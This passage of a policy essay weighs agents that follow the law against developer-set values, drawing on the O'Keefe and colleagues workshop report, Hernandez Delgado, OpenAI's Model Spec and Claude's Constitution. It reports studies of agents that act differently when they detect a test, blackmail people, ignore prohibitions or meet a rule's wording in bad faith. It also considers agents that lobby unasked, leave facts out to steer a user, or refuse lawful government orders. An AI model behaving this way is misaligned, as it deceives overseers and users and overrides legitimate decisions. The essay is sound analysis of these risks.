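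When the legislature introduces a new concept, there may be no useful decisions interpreting it. For example, the AI Act's ban on systems that generate nonconsensual intimate images has applied only since December 2, 2026. Uncertainty about what a new rule means can also last, as it has for Korea's 2015 transitional rule on company size.

An agent could use both methods and treat disagreement as a warning. If its own reading and its prediction match, and both are well grounded, it can usually act. Otherwise it should ask a lawyer or find a step that is lawful under either reading. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that consulting a lawyer on every legal question would dramatically reduce an agent's efficiency. But new provisions are a small part of the law, and the need for advice should fall as courts decide more cases.

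Relying on prediction can also give one judge too much power. In the registry case, the order might cover only members of the association. But if every agent treated the judge's reasoning as the best available prediction, landlords everywhere might stop registering within hours. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that disputes about the law governing such agents go first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases. A panel would reduce the influence of one judge's unusual views, though agents would still need a default to follow while the panel deliberated.

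### New rules that take full effect overnight

If every agent complies automatically, the result resembles perfect enforcement. Legislators often pass rules that nobody expects the authorities to enforce in full, and police and citizens develop a sense of how much deviation is tolerable. People often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. The workshop report cites a Zurich speed camera that the city scrapped after it produced millions in fines. It also discusses European data protection law, where moving from selective enforcement to automated monitoring could give rarely enforced rules a force legislators never intended.

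This problem is worse with a new rule, because people have not yet settled which breaches to tolerate. Suppose a city bans deliveries before 7 a.m. to stop lorries from waking residents. Human couriers might still leave small parcels at 6:50 without anyone complaining. A delivery company's agents would cancel every delivery before 7 from the first morning, including those to hospitals if the drafters had forgotten to exempt them.

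O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this objection. They doubt that an agent should never take an action it predicts may be unlawful, at least for some laws, and they note that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. But an agent that is allowed to break minor laws needs limits on when it can do so, and a developer who writes those limits is again deciding which laws matter. Legislators should instead write the tolerance into the rule, for example by allowing quiet deliveries or delaying the date from which it applies.

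Reliable compliance also protects users' privacy, because authorities who can trust agents to obey the law have less reason to investigate them. Full compliance would quickly reveal a badly drafted rule, too. A hospital affected by the rule would complain on the first day. Under loose enforcement, the mistake might stay in the law for years and trouble only the few people the police chose to stop.

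### When the law changes for the worse

A legislature can follow every rule for changing the law and still pass a terrible one. Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that laws can lag behind society and reflect the biases of dominant groups. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral ones.

Suppose a legislature repeals the ban on landlords secretly recording their tenants. An agent limited only by the law would install hidden microphones on the day of the repeal if a landlord it worked for asked. A law requiring landlords to record their tenants would be worse, because refusing would then be illegal.

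Constitutional rights offer some protection because courts can strike down statutes that violate them, but this may take years, and not every country has independent courts. The argument from legitimacy is also much weaker for an agent in a dictatorship. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that law need not be an agent's only limit. A developer could also forbid some legal acts, such as secret recording after a ban on it is repealed. But if a law required the recording, the agent would have to disobey either the law or its developer's values.

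### Whether lawful behavior can last

Hernandez Delgado considers the legal side of the proposal feasible but doubts that anyone can reliably make an advanced agent obey the law. An agent might behave lawfully during tests and break the law once oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The evidence includes experiments in which models changed their behavior when they recognized they were being evaluated, and others in which agents blackmailed people or ignored explicit prohibitions.

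These experiments are from 2024 and 2025, and training has since improved. Training on the advice examples from Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated misbehavior in their fictional dilemmas. But that result also comes from tests, and an agent might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current techniques provide no strong guarantee that agents will follow the law. Value-alignment has the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer a developer's values to the law. Hernandez Delgado fairly objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to expect aligning agents with law to be easier than aligning them with values. The best available answer is that legal conclusions are easier to check than moral ones, which should make failures easier to find.

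Hernandez Delgado recommends a benchmark to detect agents whose compliance depends on the situation, training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's self-image, and monitoring after release. Legal changes could make such a benchmark more informative. A tester could give an agent the same invented amendment in an obvious test and in what looks like ordinary work, then compare its behavior.

The paper also discusses whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that optimizes for the letter may look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't block. Suppose a new law requires landlords to explain the right to object "in the notice", and V's agent puts the explanation in tiny grey print on page nine. To recognize the problem, the agent has to understand why the rule exists. Hernandez Delgado argues that following the spirit of the law therefore brings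 back the problem of value-alignment, with all the disagreement that law was supposed to avoid.

Judging a law's purpose requires some moral and social understanding, but it is a narrower task than deciding what is good. Courts look for a statute's purpose in its preamble, its drafting history and earlier decisions, and an agent can do the same. An agent could think that tenants deserve less protection and still see that the required explanation is meant for them to read.

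### Agents with a reason to change the law

An agent that has to obey the law may find it useful to get the law changed. Suppose V asks an agent to increase the income from the flats, but a rent cap limits what V can charge. A law-following agent won't exceed the cap, but it could still write to every member of parliament, draft an amendment and produce thousands of comments for a public consultation, much of which may be legal. A sufficiently persuasive agent would treat the cap mainly as an obstacle to remove, so the cap would do less to limit its plans.

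An agent could also influence the law by omitting information. V might ask how to pay for a new roof. If the agent mentions higher rents but not the available repair grant, V may start campaigning against the rent cap without knowing about the grant.

Existing law bans the crudest methods of changing the law, such as bribery and threats. O'Keefe and colleagues exclude similar methods from an agent's predictions about courts, since an agent that counted on corrupting a judge would be predicting its own success at breaking the law. But ordinary persuasion is legal, so the duty to follow the law doesn't stop an agent from using it. Intent-alignment helps, because V asked for more income, not a political campaign.

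A developer could add a rule that an agent may try to influence legislation only when a person has specifically asked it to, and must disclose its part in the work. A complete ban would go too far, because people have a right to petition their representatives and may want an agent's help. An agent that notices a badly outdated law should also be able to tell its user.

### Values beside the law

That rule about lobbying would have to come from the developer, at least until a legislature adopts it. The largest developers already give their models principles of this kind. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions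 and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

Obedience to law is not one of the five values. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that an earlier revision narrowed the rule on illegal activity from not promoting, facilitating or engaging in it to not actively doing things that violate the law. The overview of a later version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since replaced, listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. As a reason to obey the law, this is closer to the view of Holmes's bad man, who obeys to avoid penalties, than to Hart's internal point of view, which accepts the law as a guide to conduct.

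The current Spec also has something like a rule of recognition for instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec's chain of command sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is close to O'Keefe and colleagues' objection to value-alignment, although OpenAI relies more on its own rules and its customers' instructions than on legislation.

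Anthropic gives its models' own values a larger role. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Its high-level values override any other instructions or policies from Anthropic or a user, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The document is also meant to change over time. According to another Lawfare article, Anthropic's framing overstates the constitution's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape the model's behavior lies. In Hart's terms, Anthropic alone controls the constitution's rule of change.

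Values of this kind slow the effect of legal changes. If a legislature allowed landlords to secretly record their tenants, a model trained to care about the people it affects might still refuse to help. The same inertia can hold back reforms, as in the home-grown cannabis example. Developers therefore need to distinguish the few refusals that should survive any change in the law from those that only reflected the law at the time. Written principles may not settle the difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and don't teach what OpenAI wants when a decision is hard.

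The weight such values should have depends on whom the agent serves. If V's agent refuses to record tenants, V can still do it personally where the law allows, so the refusal does little to obstruct the legislature. In a government that runs largely on AI agents, a developer whose models refused lawful orders could block the policies of elected officials. But agents that accept every valid change would carry out a cruel statute more completely than human officials, some of whom would refuse or resign. For government agents, it makes sense to let the law decide almost everything, keep the list of additional refusals short, and have the legislature approve that list in public.
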